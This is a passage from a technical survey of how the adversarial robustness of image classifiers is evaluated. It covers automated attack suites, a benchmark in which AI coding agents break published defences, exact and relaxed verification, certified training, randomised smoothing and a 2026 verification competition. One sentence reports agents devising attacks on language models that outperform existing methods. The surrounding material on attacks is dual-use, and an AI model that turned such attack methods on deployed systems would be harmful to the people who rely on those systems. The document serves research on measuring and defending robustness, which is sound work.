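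They built one attack suite for limits on each pixel and one for limits on the total squared change, then ran both unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The suites did at least as well as earlier ones on all but one defence, and for 29 defences they gave a lower accuracy than any previously known. AutoAttack had therefore overstated the robustness of most of these defences, at least slightly.

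*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) gives the program more freedom. Its tool breaks known attacks into reusable techniques and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. It partly rediscovered attacks that experts had made by hand, and sometimes improved on them. According to the paper, however, the list of techniques is incomplete and experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

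An AI agent that can read and rewrite a defence's code has fewer limits. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can break defences this way. Carlini and Tramèr, who were both on the team, had also worked on the study that called adaptive attacks impossible to automate. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code or other public versions, and 24 that Google had rewritten as simple exercises. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. A defence counts as broken if the agent reduces its accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

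The agent works in four stages. Of the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 31 run correctly, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a useful single-step attack on 13, and broke 11, or about 21%. When a defence had no useful gradient, the model often failed to find a substitute. In one case it wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version did not have.

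The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results from newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the rewritten exercises, so much of the difficulty seems to come from handling messy code. Coding agents have improved greatly since these July 2025 results, so current agents could probably break more.

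Even a perfect attacker might not reach a 100% success rate, because some defences do make a network more robust. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so an attack succeeds only if it lowers accuracy below half of that, 43.57%. AutoAttack lowers it to 44.04%, so it narrowly fails.

The agents' successes still contradict a strict reading of the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tramèr and colleagues thought an expert was needed for work such as making a defence differentiable and checking that the gradient is useful. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for new defences.

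## Exact verification and certified bounds

An attack bounds a network's true robust accuracy only from above. A lower bound requires a proof for each image, known as a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the network's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested has both an upper and a lower bound on its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which is the upper bound, and 93.32% certified accuracy, which is the lower bound. AutoAttack reduced the upper bound to 93.96%, so we know the true robust accuracy to within 0.64 percentage points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

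The certificate also bounds the obscurity, which is the share of images for which an attack misses existing adversarial examples. That share was between 2.42% and 3.06% for the designers' attack and at most 0.64% for AutoAttack.

None of the other eight MNIST networks in the study kept more than 92.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their true robust accuracies can be no higher. The proof therefore establishes that the certified network is the most robust of the nine on these images, and no future attack can change this ranking.

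### Exact verification

Many networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged (the unit is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on and off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest margin within the budget. An exact verifier covers every combination of on and off units.

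Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. It has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0)

margin = h₂ − h₁

The margin is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the network errs if it falls below zero. An attacker can move x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The input to the second unit then stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so that unit is always on. The input to the first ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, which leaves two cases:

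- If the first unit is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.3, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4.
- If the first unit is on, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.3.

The margin is at least 0.1 in both cases, so this input has no adversarial example within the budget.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave this kind of search to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided unit, with input x and output y, they added a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

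y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values x can take, which are −0.1 and 0.3 for the first unit above. Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal x.

With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. In practice the solver can discard many cases at once when a bound shows that none of them contains an adversarial example. A small budget also leaves few units undecided. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 were undecided per image, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds for each one. A network of the same shape trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds to verify.

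Their largest network, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, has 107,496 units. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But that network classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly, so the size of a verified network is a poor guide to its usefulness.

### How many adversarial examples attacks miss

For five MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues resolved every test image, so their results give the exact robust accuracy and a direct test of PGD. The four convolutional networks had the same shape, and each was trained for its own budget with a method that optimises a certificate:

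| Network | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| Fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |

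At a budget of 0.1, PGD overstated accuracy by well under a percentage point. But of the correctly classified images that an attacker could make the network misclassify, PGD missed about 11% on the first network and 43% on the fourth. A budget of 0.4 is extreme, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image uniformly grey.

PGD mostly misses images whose nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the random start, because fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example when only a small part of the neighbourhood is adversarial. They also point out that someone could train a network whose nearest adversarial examples all lie just inside the budget. Such a network would do well under PGD without being robust. Their analysis of the misses used a single start per image, so restarts would probably find some of the missed adversarial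 examples.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured distances instead of error rates. It tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. For each of the nine wrong labels on each of ten images, they started from the attack's result and repeatedly used a verifier to check whether a smaller change would also produce the wrong label, halving the range of possible distances each time.

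The verifier finished 38 of these 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on a copy trained on PGD examples. On both networks, the smallest possible change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack found, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. Taking random steps before the descent did not help the attack much. A small step towards the true minimum did, but an attacker would need to know where that minimum was.

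The effect of a 12% error in distance depends on the budget. If the smallest change an attack finds is 0.21 when 0.19 would suffice, the attack fails at a budget of 0.20 but succeeds at 0.25. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that the misses concentrate near the edge of the budget.

The same experiment provides rare direct evidence about adversarial training. In the 35 cases where the search finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the average smallest change needed to fool the network rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper's figure of a 423% improvement is the ratio of the two averages, not the percentage increase. Obscurity cannot explain the increase, because the verifier does not depend on gradients. However, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one in 7 of the 35 cases, and both networks were tiny.

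### Interval bounds

Exact verification is too slow for most networks, so researchers often accept a looser bound that they can compute quickly. The simplest method follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. If the inputs z to a layer lie between l and u, the weighted sums Wz + b lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. To get the lowest sum, each positive weight takes its input's lowest value and each negative weight takes its highest.

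For the small network above, the calculation goes as follows:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| h₂ − h₁ | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |

The lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so interval bounds give no certificate, even though the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It combines the lowest h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.6, and no single input produces both. The error tends to grow with every layer.

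A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between the units. It uses the solver's constraints from above but lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The output of an undecided unit can then be at most

y ≤ u · (x − l) / (u − l)

which is 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) for the first unit. The lowest possible margin under this rule is 0.05, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3. This is still below the true 0.1, but it is positive, so it certifies the input.

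In this example, interval bounds work up to a budget of 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. Tjeng and colleagues found a gap of about this size on small MNIST networks with ordinary training. They compared fast methods, several of which use linear relaxations, and even the best certified less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. The gap was larger for deeper networks.

### Training for certificates

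Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, such as the loss at the worst logits that interval arithmetic allows, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. If the upper bound is low, the true worst-case loss must be low too, so a network cannot score well just by making adversarial examples hard to find. But the network must also have tight bounds, which restricts what it can learn.

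Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six networks that were among the best certified classifiers available. MTL-IBP, the training method, mixes the loss under an attack with the interval loss. The exact verifier α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

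| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
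| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the unresolved images to the certified ones.

At 8/255, certification comes with a large loss of accuracy. The standard certified network's clean accuracy is about 30 points below that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the RobustBench leader keeps 73.71%. Both are very probably more robust than the certified network, but nobody has proved it.

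Certified training loses less clean accuracy at smaller perturbation budgets, and the loss depends on the training method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best score. In part of their comparison, plain interval training and CROWN-IBP, which adds linear relaxations, gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high clean accuracy. MTL-IBP and SABR, another recent method, did better where certified accuracy was high. A paper that reports one configuration per method can therefore make either pair of methods look better.

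### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids following bounds through the network at all. It builds a new classifier g from an existing network f by a vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + noise

The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel value. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly and still overlaps heavily with the old one. The votes therefore cannot change much, however erratic f is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then g keeps its answer for every change shorter than

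R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. For the linear score from the second section, this radius is exact. A picture that scores 0.5 gets a radius of 0.90, its distance from the boundary, for any σ.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25 in their CIFAR-10 tests. With that setting, if the network gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, the radius is still only 0.95. At 99.9% confidence, about one certificate in 1,000 could be false.

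The guarantee applies to g, and the network f may be as fragile as before. The protection requires a vote on each image, which takes hundreds or thousands of evaluations. A vote with few samples can also differ from the answer the theorem covers.

The noise also lowers accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 levels out of 255, so f has to recognise very noisy pictures. More noise raises the radius for a given p but makes p harder to keep high. The noise in smoothing is much larger than the changes it guards against, which is why smoothing stops an attacker within its radius while robustness to the small random changes discussed earlier does not.

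### Which bound is loose

If a network's certified accuracy is 38% and its accuracy under attack is 61%, the gap alone doesn't show whether the network is fragile and the attack weak, or the network is robust and the proof method weak. In Tjeng and colleagues' table, the network with a budget of 0.4 had almost exactly these figures, and its true robust accuracy was 51%. The attack accounted for about 10 points of the gap and the certificate for the other 13 or 14. For the fully connected network, the certificate accounted for nearly all of a 6-point gap.

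A network can have any degree of robustness even if its certified lower bound on robustness is zero. Fast certification methods give weak bounds on networks not trained for them, so failing to certify an adversarially trained network is very weak evidence that it isn't robust.

When the bounds on robust accuracy are far apart, an indirect test can suggest which one is loose. For one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, the solver ran out of time on 16% of images, so they could only place the true robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in the network's first layer and 25% of those in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 points, but the solver finished far more often and placed the pruned network's robust accuracy between 81.74% and 84.97%. This proves nothing about the original, which is a different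 network, but it suggests that the original's lower bound was the loose one and its true robust accuracy was near the top of its range.

Loose certificates can make a ranking wrong, as weak attacks can. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255 in the previous table, the standard one has almost 6 points more certified accuracy. But the wide one has more than twice as many unresolved images, so it may be more robust. We can't tell until someone resolves enough of those images.

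### The 2026 verification competition

Each tool in the competition receives a network, a set of allowed inputs and a time limit, and must produce a proof or a counterexample. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164. It computes bounds from linear relaxations on a graphics card, and when a bound is too loose, it splits an undecided unit into its two cases and bounds each separately. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

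These totals make verification look more complete than it is. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. On networks for CIFAR-100 with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems that remained after the organisers removed the easiest ones, taking at most 100 seconds for each. On small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, it solved 61.5% at a budget of only 1/255. It also solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of them let the attacker change only one pixel.

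One set of problems also tests attacks, because its designers trained networks with hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for counterexamples with PGD, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Because these networks were designed to defeat PGD, the result does not measure how often PGD fails on ordinary networks.

### What a certificate leaves out

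A certificate covers one image and one set of changes, so each new image needs its own proof. A certificate for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel does not cover changing a single pixel by 9. A certificate for one norm also gives only a weak guarantee in another. An L2 smoothing radius of 0.95 covers changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 4 levels each. Conversely, a per-pixel certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, because an attacker could put the entire change into one pixel. None of these certificates covers cropping or rotation.

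The proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds after each operation, and the rounding can depend on the software and the order of the operations. If the lowest margin is extremely small, a certified image could still get the wrong label on some machine. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026, counterexamples had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the outputs with one fixed version of the software.

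Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Many of these wrong answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. One tool's 955 errors came largely from a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the competition gave it full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's score is suspect because it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The designers of the transformer test had removed the images for which a long PGD attack succeeded, which left few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

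Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy below 100% already allows for failures. Running strong attacks on certified images is therefore a way to check the verifier that takes little compute, though it can miss a false proof for the same reasons it can miss an adversarial example. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.
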